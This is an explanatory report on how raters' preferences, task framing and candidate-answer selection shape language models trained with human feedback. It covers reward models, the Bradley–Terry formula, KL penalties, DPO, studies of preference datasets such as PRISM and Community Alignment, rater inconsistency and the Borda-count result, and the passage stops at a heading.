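# How raters' preferences and framing choices shape language models trained with human feedback

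## How a rater's choice becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people preferred. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language. The paper describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made the default model for its paying developers in January 2022. The training data for RLHF comes from raters (also called "annotators" or "labellers"), who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one.

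A rater who picks the better of two answers also picks its format, tone, degree of confidence and way of describing the subject, whether or not the rater had these in mind. Training can turn each of them into a regular feature of the finished model's answers, depending on the steps between the rater's choice and the finished model. In an invented example, a user asks, "Is burglary rising in my city?" Answer A is a bulleted list of yearly figures. Answer B is a cautious paragraph explaining that the count depends on how many victims go to the police and that one year's change may be noise.

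### From raw text to a pair of answers

A model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the internet. Predicting a web page is a different task from answering a question. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, the pretrained model that InstructGPT was built on, in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. A pretrained model might likewise follow the burglary question with more questions, as if continuing a forum page.

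Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts. In this report, "base model" means the model at this stage, before preference training.

The base model answers the same prompt several times, and the answers differ because it draws its words at random. If a rater sees answers A and B and picks A, the training record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, which together are called a preference pair. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, which may have been the figures, the bullets or the shorter length. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.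 To save time, OpenAI had InstructGPT's raters rank four to nine answers at once, which yields six to thirty-six pairs per ranking.

### From the pair to a score

No company could pay a person to judge every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the preference pairs, so that it gives any answer a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

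P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 50%. If the list scores 1.2 and the paragraph 0.4, a difference of 0.8, the formula predicts that raters choose the list 69% of the time. A difference of 2 would raise that to 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding five points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and set it so that the answers people had written scored zero on average.

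Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the reward model incurs a loss of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss. Before it has learned anything about burglary, the model might score both answers at zero, for a loss of 0.69. If it later scores the chosen answer at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.4, the loss falls to 0.37. Had the rater picked the cautious paragraph instead, those same scores would have given a loss of 1.17, and training would have raised the cautious paragraph's score relative to the other answer's. A single pair changes the scores very little. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, so a preference for lists would have to recur across many of them to have a noticeable effect.

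### From the score to a changed model

The last stage changes the language model itself, which is called the policy when treated as a probability distribution over answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. The roughly 31,000 prompts in this stage had no human labels, so raters influenced it only through the reward model's scores.

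Training does not maximise the score alone. The objective is the average, over prompts x and the policy's answers y, of

r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gave it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty (most papers write β for this weight). The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

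InstructGPT set the weight λ to 0.02. At that weight, doubling the probability of the burglary list incurs a penalty of 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014 points, compared with a lead of 0.8 in the invented scores. Reward scales differ between models, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it suggests how a mild preference among raters can become a consistent behaviour in the model. A lower λ allows more optimisation pressure, so training pushes the policy further from the base model towards high-scoring answers.

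Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the base model and lowers that of the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model because λ · log(π / π_base) replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

### InstructGPT's raters

InstructGPT still has the best public account of who supplied such choices. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how closely candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers about sensitive text and the ranking of answers. Of the 19 contractors who later answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, though each of these percentages represents only a few people. About three quarters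 were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

The training raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while random choices between two answers would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. Still, a different rater would have recorded a different preference on more than a quarter of comparisons. Most of these disagreements would have gone unnoticed because OpenAI, to save money, had only one contractor label most comparisons.

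To test whether these 40 raters had unusual preferences, OpenAI used a separate group from the same two vendors who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. The new raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the original 40 did, 77.3% of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. So the model had learned more than the quirks of particular raters. The check provides little evidence about people whom neither vendor would have hired, and Ouyang and colleagues state that the group does not represent everyone who uses the model or is affected by it.

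*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the model, names the company's researchers as a second source of preferences, after the raters, because they guided the raters through written instructions, comments on specific examples and informal conversation. Customers also had an influence, because most of the prompts for the comparisons came from them.

### What has changed since 2022

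For some questions, a program can now do the rater's job. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, typically of whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code works. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes mathematics and coding as the method's usual uses, and adds that developers may want to reward more than a correct answer, such as style, consistency or length. For the burglary question, a program could check the figures in answer A against a police table, but the table could not settle whether the figures belong in a list or how much caution should surround them.

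For open-ended questions of that kind, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant signals, preferences and rubrics. A rubric lists written criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the judgments into one reward. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model applies written principles in place of a person. Some studies report better results from rubrics than from preference-trained reward models, for example at following instructions. Developers also use rubrics to generate artificial preference pairs, and use preference pairs to train models that write rubrics. Human raters' leanings can therefore persist in a system even if its final stage uses no human raters.

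The public does not know how much of a current model's manner comes from people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Newcomers often skip human data because it costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Some applications instead show ordinary users two answers and record which one they pick, though a company may use those picks only to evaluate its models.

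Cox (2026) reported in September, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that OpenAI still has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several had lost the work for handing it to an AI. Eight days earlier, Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) had described people reading ChatGPT users' prompts for the same purpose. Neither report establishes how much of the work is comparing answers. The dismissals make it less certain that "human" feedback comes from people, since a label that a contractor gets from a chatbot is recorded as the contractor's own.

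### Where a habit can enter

When a finished model answers the burglary question with a bulleted list, the habit could have come from the base model, the candidate answers, the rater's choice or the optimisation, so the list alone doesn't show that raters like lists.

The base model may already have written lists, because the crime pages in its pretraining text used them or because the people who wrote the demonstration answers did so. The obvious way to check is to compare the model before and after preference training.

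Raters can only express a preference between the answers they are shown. If both answers to the burglary question are lists, no rater can choose a paragraph. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only better than the alternatives shown, and that both answers may be wrong. Developers also prefer to generate candidates with the model in training or a closely related one, because training works better that way. The base model's tendencies therefore largely determine which answers the rater sees.

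OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early case of models learning a habit from raters' choices. OpenAI had asked raters of summaries only to ensure accuracy. The raters preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the models learned to copy, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted. In its next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI closely monitored the agreement between researchers and raters and gave the raters frequent feedback.

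Optimisation can have effects that no rater chose. PPO training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Increasing the penalty for departing from the starting model did not fully reverse the decline. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into PPO training reversed more of it, which suggests that the training method was the cause.

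Raters' choices depend on two kinds of framing. Task framing is the wording, order and layout of the question put to the rater. For the burglary pair, "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer is more accurate?" are two task framings. Answer framing is what an answer stresses, omits or treats as the cause of a problem. An answer that links burglary to too little policing and one that links it to poverty have different answer framings, even if they cite the same figures. Task framing can change which of these answers the rater chooses.

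OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the InstructGPT project. It told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. A rater could in good faith have picked the burglary list under the first instruction and the cautious paragraph under the second. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that their instructions made the model more likely to hedge. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the unpredictable factors. Because the instructions told raters to reward epistemic humility, they may have favoured hedged answers, which the reward model then learned to score highly. OpenAI did not train a second model on differently instructed raters to compare, and Ouyang and colleagues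 call for more study of how instructions and interface design affect the data and the model.

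## What raters are shown, and what their choices measure

A rater's choice between two answers can reveal preferences only about the ways the answers differ. If both answers to the burglary question recommended more policing, the data would not show that a rater disliked that advice.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. A measurable preference is a feature on which the two answers in a pair differ, so a rater's choice can provide evidence about whether they favor it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer raters chose. Measurable preferences depend on how the developer produced the candidate answers, so a developer can examine them before paying raters.

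### Candidate answers that resemble one another

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model rarely writes the religious answer, few pairs will contain it, and the dataset can't show how many people would have chosen it.

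The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how far models fall short of the range of human tastes. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked one of four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The team curated the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the opposing values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in a worldwide values survey: traditional versus secular, and "survival" (economic and physical security) versus "self-expression" (individual autonomy). People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in all five countries.

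The models' answers expressed a narrower range of values than people's did. The team gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o judge which values the answers expressed. In English, almost every model's average fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, and only 41% of the human scores lay within the models' range. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, usually the most that a rater sees at once, none expressed traditional or survival values 60–80% of the time. GPT-4o had matched the team's labels in only 80–91% of cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but errors of that size could hardly explain such a large gap.

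Asking for variety widened the range of values in the models' answers, but raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model draws its words, did not reliably do so. The team told a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30% to 53%. So the models could write such answers but seldom did by default. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons.

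### From answer pairs to a list of preferences

Earlier studies of preference data usually tested a guess, such as that raters like long answers. Movva and colleagues designed a three-step method to also find preferences nobody had thought to look for.

The researchers first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but people can't interpret it. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few features. It can use 32 features for a whole dataset, but only about four for any one pair of answers. This limit forces it to pick out differences that recur. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it, negative if answer B does, and zero if it plays no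 part.

Next, the researchers give each feature a plain-language label. They show a language model five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and prompt it to describe how the answers differ. A label might be "uses emojis" or "answers directly without clarifying questions". A second model then marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the label better. The researchers keep the label only if those marks correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass this check.

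The last step relates the features to the raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. Without the length term, a preference for longer answers could look like a preference for a feature that tends to occur in them. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to read. A figure of −34% means that an answer's predicted chance of winning is 34 percentage points lower when it has more of the feature than when its rival does.

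Such a figure is a correlation. If answers with headings also tend to be better organised, some of raters' apparent preference for headings may be a preference for organisation. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn the feature in either case.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved an average of 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting choices. The figure was 93% for LMArena, a public site where visitors compare models, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF is therefore missing from the list of features.

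Some Community Alignment raters wrote down the reasons for their choices. In a sample of 5,000 of these choices, the reason matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, the match rate was 33%, so some of the agreement comes from labels broad enough to fit almost any reason.

The method also misses preferences for accuracy, because embeddings probably don't encode whether an answer is correct and the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. For the burglary pair, it might detect a preference for bullet points or for caution, but not for the right figures.

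### What PRISM and Community Alignment can measure

Two of the seven datasets show how much depends on the candidate answers. One is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk with language models, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. A participant's opening message received up to four answers from models drawn from a pool of 21. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

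Raters for Community Alignment and PRISM received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but their choices measure different things. In PRISM, the answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. For example, when asked about abortion, one model gives information and another declines to answer. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the content varies. One answer may emphasize the environment and another social justice, or one may offer practical steps and another a change of mindset.

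Movva and colleagues think the sampling explains the contrast, since PRISM drew on 21 models and Community Alignment asked one model for answers reflecting diverse values. The datasets also differ in other ways, but Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence. They used four standard training methods to try to teach models each of the four Inglehart–Welzel values. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers and much better with sets of answers that one model had written to be diverse. Using many models therefore does not guarantee varied answers, at least on these dimensions.

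PRISM also provides little evidence about how length affects ratings. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. After the opening message, both answers came from the model that the participant had rated highest. These answers were more alike than answers from different models, and their scores were closer together.

The same limit may help explain a puzzle in PRISM. Before the conversations, participants said how important they found qualities such as factuality and creativity. Their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. People who care a great deal about facts may have seen several equally factual answers and had to choose on some other basis.

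### Conflicts between datasets

Raters in most of the datasets favour direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, a direct answer with concrete suggestions has a win rate 36 points higher. Most other preferences are specific to particular datasets, and some reverse from one dataset to another.

Movva and colleagues compared the datasets on the same dozen general features, using a language model to judge which answer showed more of each feature in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone is a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it is the largest disadvantage of any feature in the comparison. Reddit users favour answers that take a critical stance and emphasise harms, while Community Alignment's raters tend to reject them. Raters' preferences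 also conflict between datasets on whether a model should refuse harmful requests.

These conflicts could reflect different tastes, different settings, or both, because the comparison changes the people and the setting together. Someone who enjoys a stranger's joke on a forum may not want one from an assistant. In the Reddit data, the "answers" are comments by other users, and the "choices" are votes. The researchers kept pairs in which the more popular comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

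The conflict still matters for training because developers commonly mix datasets. A reward model trained on both Reddit and HH-RLHF would get opposite training signals about jokes. Movva and colleagues warn that such preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, but they did not test this by training a model on a conflicting mixture.

### The sustainability result

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points. Hostility or indifference to environmental concerns seemed a doubtful explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so Movva and colleagues examined the pairs of answers.

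One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen answer suggested a classic tuxedo, and the rejected one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another user, a beginner, wanted help building a website. The rejected answer opened with the site's environmental impact and advised finding a host that runs on renewable energy. Movva and colleagues conclude that raters rejected these answers mostly because sustainability had little to do with the requests.

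Other results from the same dataset fit this explanation. Raters also tended to pass over answers that emphasised community ties, technological solutions or spiritual reflection, which suggests they were impatient with any theme imposed on a practical question. The request for "diverse values" may have produced many of these themes, because it required the model to express four sets of values even in advice about evening wear. If so, the technique that makes more preferences measurable also has raters compare plain answers with slightly odd ones.

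Irrelevance probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Its size varied with raters' politics and country, which would be surprising if they were all reacting only to an off-topic remark. In a third example, about why remote work is growing, the rejected answer mentioned lower emissions from commuting, which is at least on topic. The raters' politics are weak evidence too, because a person can care about the climate and still not want to hear about it when choosing a suit.

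Preference pairs don't record why raters chose one answer over another, so a reward model could learn to score answers lower for discussing sustainability, even when the question is about home insulation, where sustainability is relevant. Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not test whether it happens.

### Do choices reflect stable preferences?

InstructGPT's raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The same rater might also choose differently on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine raters' choices, because some choices may not express a preference.

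The argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times correlated only weakly. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Later, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others described constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The wording of the options can change the result. For example, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent.

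Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types, which the burglary pair can illustrate:

- A rater with a non-attitude has no view on how to present burglary figures but has to click on something.
- A rater with a constructed preference thinks about usefulness on Monday and picks the list, then thinks about honesty on Thursday and picks the cautious paragraph.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer.
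- A rater with a genuine preference would usually make the same choice again, even if the wording or order changed.

Repeating a question may not reveal that raters interpret it differently, since each could still answer consistently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

#### Repeated answers in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in PRISM by searching for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once. They found 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35 points. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another had scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

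The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. They judged the last to be a genuine but unsettled view.

These numbers can't show how common unstable responses are, because the researchers selected the cases for being unstable. Their broader estimates don't establish this either. The main text reports large inconsistencies in more than 5% of raters, while an appendix, using a wider pool of comparisons, reports them in 99.4% of PRISM's testable raters.

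The categories also depend heavily on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues. They assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. A careless movement of the slider would look the same as a non-attitude. They reply that carelessness would not produce such a clear link between the type of content and the type of inconsistency, but their classification method partly built in that link.

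A participant's scores can also change without changing which answer they prefer, and training usually depends on which answer scored higher. If all of a participant's scores fell by 30 points between sessions, every choice would stay the same. PRISM's participants rated several answers side by side, without seeing a number, so a greeting might reasonably get 50 next to three equally good greetings and 100 next to a broken reply. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings. The 44 cases therefore show that scores are unstable, but nobody knows how many would have produced a different preference pair.

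#### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The second test uses the dataset from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). A hundred people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw only the requests, with no answers to compare.

Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find seven pairs of similar requests. They judged three pairs to be equivalent apart from their wording, and expected each person to give both requests about the same score. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. The three pairs gave quite different results:

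| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems at a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The averages for the reactor pair are 15 points apart. Raters as a group found one version more harmful, so perhaps they didn't see the two as equivalent. The software pair is better evidence of instability, because more than a fifth of raters scored its two requests very differently even though the averages almost match. But one of those requests ruled out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asked for detailed steps, and some people could reasonably care about that difference.

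Embeddings measure closeness of meaning, so they are only a rough guide to whether two requests are equivalent. One of the researchers judged all seven similar pairs and found that four differed in how harmful they were. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by having a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, while keeping the core meaning. The final set can contain two versions of the same original, so a search for similar requests may find pairs that were written to differ in harm.

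PluriHarms also never showed a person the same request twice, so the 16.7% combines the effect of wording with the ordinary imprecision of placing a judgment on a 100-point scale. In Ghafouri and colleagues' own survey, two of 15 participants (about 13%) changed their score by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings.

#### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether raters' inconsistency changes a group's label. They simulated small panels by drawing five PluriHarms raters at a time and taking the majority view of whether a request was harmful. They report that excluding the less consistent half of the raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. The excluded raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, so removing them makes the labels stricter.

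The appendix suggests a smaller effect. Seventeen labels flip when the panels contain only the more consistent raters, and 11 flip when they contain only the less consistent ones. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, 17 flips would be 11%, and the combined 28 would be 18.7%. The headline figure may therefore combine the two counts, although Ghafouri and colleagues do not say so. Removing either half of the raters flips some labels, which is expected in a dataset that Li and colleagues filled with borderline cases.

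To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme with the spread across random sets of requests that the same person had rated. They counted a wide spread within a theme as inconsistency. But PluriHarms contains both mild and serious requests on the same theme, and a careful rater should score them differently. Someone who gives every request about self-harm a 95 would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried question from a dangerous one. The filter may therefore remove some of the more discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

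The survey research makes it likely that some preference data records no settled preference, but these tests don't establish how much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring this more directly by giving each rater 5–8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. For preference pairs, that would show how often raters change their choice.

When raters have no settled preference, the effect on training depends on how they choose instead. Suppose raters with a real view choose the burglary list 69% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.8 in reward. If a fifth of all choices are coin flips, the list wins only 65% of the time and its lead shrinks to about 0.63. The list still scores higher, and collecting more choices would make that clearer. Constructed preferences can do more harm if the same surface feature catches most raters' attention, because their choices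 then favor responses with that feature and the reward model learns to reward it.

### Strain on raters

Working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use "state" to mean a rater's mood, attention and emotional self-control during the work. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical help. Nobody has yet shown that this happens to people who compare model answers.

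The argument rests on the difference between random and systematic error. Let p₀ be the usual probability that raters prefer answer A, f the share of choices that they make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The proportion of choices that favour A is then

p₀ + f · δ

If strain affects a fifth of the choices and raises the probability of choosing answer A by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the one-fifth and 15-point values only as an illustration. A reward model that fits the resulting choices exactly would give answer A a lead of about 0.12. Collecting more choices under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but would not bring it back to 50%.

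This holds even if the raters are strained independently. Shared conditions, such as the same employer, schedule and distressing material, add another problem by making raters' errors similar. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and responses within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but does not enlarge it.

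Ordinary quality checks could miss the problem. Raters under the same strain might agree with each other, and a reward model tested on more choices from the same workforce would appear accurate.

The evidence that raters are under strain comes mostly from related jobs. Researchers and journalists have documented that content moderators and people who label unsafe text face repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high workloads and limited psychological support. Some of these workers may also compare model answers, or the comparisons may themselves involve abuse or self-harm. Public sources don't show how often either happens, and nobody has measured how similar strained raters' choices are.

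The hypothesis predicts that raters' preference for validating answers will grow as they read more distressing material. A company with the right records could check this, controlling for changes in the prompts, the instructions and the model that wrote the answers. If raters' choices stayed stable after those controls, the hypothesis would be weaker. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a pilot study on public models, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. To find out whether strain causes the shift, researchers would need to compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, an experiment that would require ethical review.

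## How the reward model turns choices into one score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the modified model on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

When raters disagree about a pair, the reward model learns to predict the split. If 69 of 100 raters choose the burglary list over the cautious paragraph, the loss is lowest when the list's score is 0.8 higher than the paragraph's. With three or more answers, an exact fit may be impossible. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the list to the paragraph, 60% prefer the paragraph to a one-line reply, and 60% prefer the one-line reply to the list. No three scores can match all three proportions, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does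 Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training favors the scores whose predictions come closest to the actual proportions. Pairs that raters compared more often count for more.

### What a single score leaves out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that a single number determines every preference and that it doesn't matter which rater made the choice. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

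A lead of 0.8 could mean that every rater picks the list about 69% of the time. It could also mean that 69% of raters always pick the list and 31% always pick the paragraph. A developer might want to handle these cases differently, but the reward model gives the same scores in both.

The score also can't show how much each rater cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this with a small example. Suppose all raters value answer A at 0, while half value answer B at 3 and half at −1. B averages 1, so it is the better answer. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, B averages −1 and A is better. Half the raters choose B in both cases, so the preference pairs are identical and no training method could use them to tell the cases apart. The strength ratings that developers commonly discard would recover some of this information.

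### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a poorer student, the same information may decide whether college is affordable. The reward model isn't given users' incomes or how much the information matters to each of them, so it learns to give lower scores to answers that include it.

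Their main theorem shows that training on such conflicting choices ranks the answers by Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point each time a voter places a rival below it. For a reward model, the equivalent of a candidate's points is the share of raters who choose an answer over an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

An example from one of their proofs can be adapted to the burglary question by adding a third answer, a single line stating that burglary is up. Suppose 60% of raters rank the list first, then the paragraph, then the one-line reply. Another 30% rank the paragraph first, then the one-line reply, then the list. The remaining 10% rank the one-line reply first, then the paragraph, then the list.

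| Answer | Chosen over the list | Chosen over the paragraph | Chosen over the one-line reply | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious paragraph | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| One-line reply | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Most raters would choose the list over either of the other replies, but the paragraph gets the highest score because nearly everyone prefers it to the one-line reply. The best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for the paragraph, 1.03 for the list and 0 for the one-line reply. These scores predict that 54% of raters would choose the paragraph over the list, but 60% chose the list.

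This happens because minimizing the loss makes each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The list's actual shares, 60% and 60%, total 120%, and so do its predicted shares, 46% and 74%. The paragraph's shares total 130%. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins overall, so the answer with the most actual wins overall must have the highest score, even if it loses to its closest rival.

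Without the one-line reply, the list would win 60 to 40. The choice of candidate answers can therefore also affect the result because a poor third answer can change the order of two good ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes this dependence explicit and shows that DPO, which has no separate reward model, produces the same ordering. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), adding near-duplicates of an answer can also change the winner, and the rule can favour a widely acceptable second choice over what a majority strongly wants. In the table, only 30% of raters put the winning answer first.

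Raters could also manipulate the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like the list best chose the one-line reply over the paragraph, even though they prefer the paragraph, the list would rank first.

The theorem holds exactly only with unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the result does not carry over to reward models restricted to linear functions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another exception, that the ranking follows the pairwise majority if a single rater labels each pair. This resembles InstructGPT, where most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, although one person's choice is weak evidence of what a majority would prefer.

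Not all disagreement distorts the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches the answers' average value if raters' errors are spread in the same way over all the answers, as ordinary carelessness might be. Distortion arises when some answers divide people much more than others. Even then, the Borda count's tendency to discount extreme valuations can be useful, because although it disadvantages the low-income students, it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme tastes.

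#### An experiment with mixed instructions

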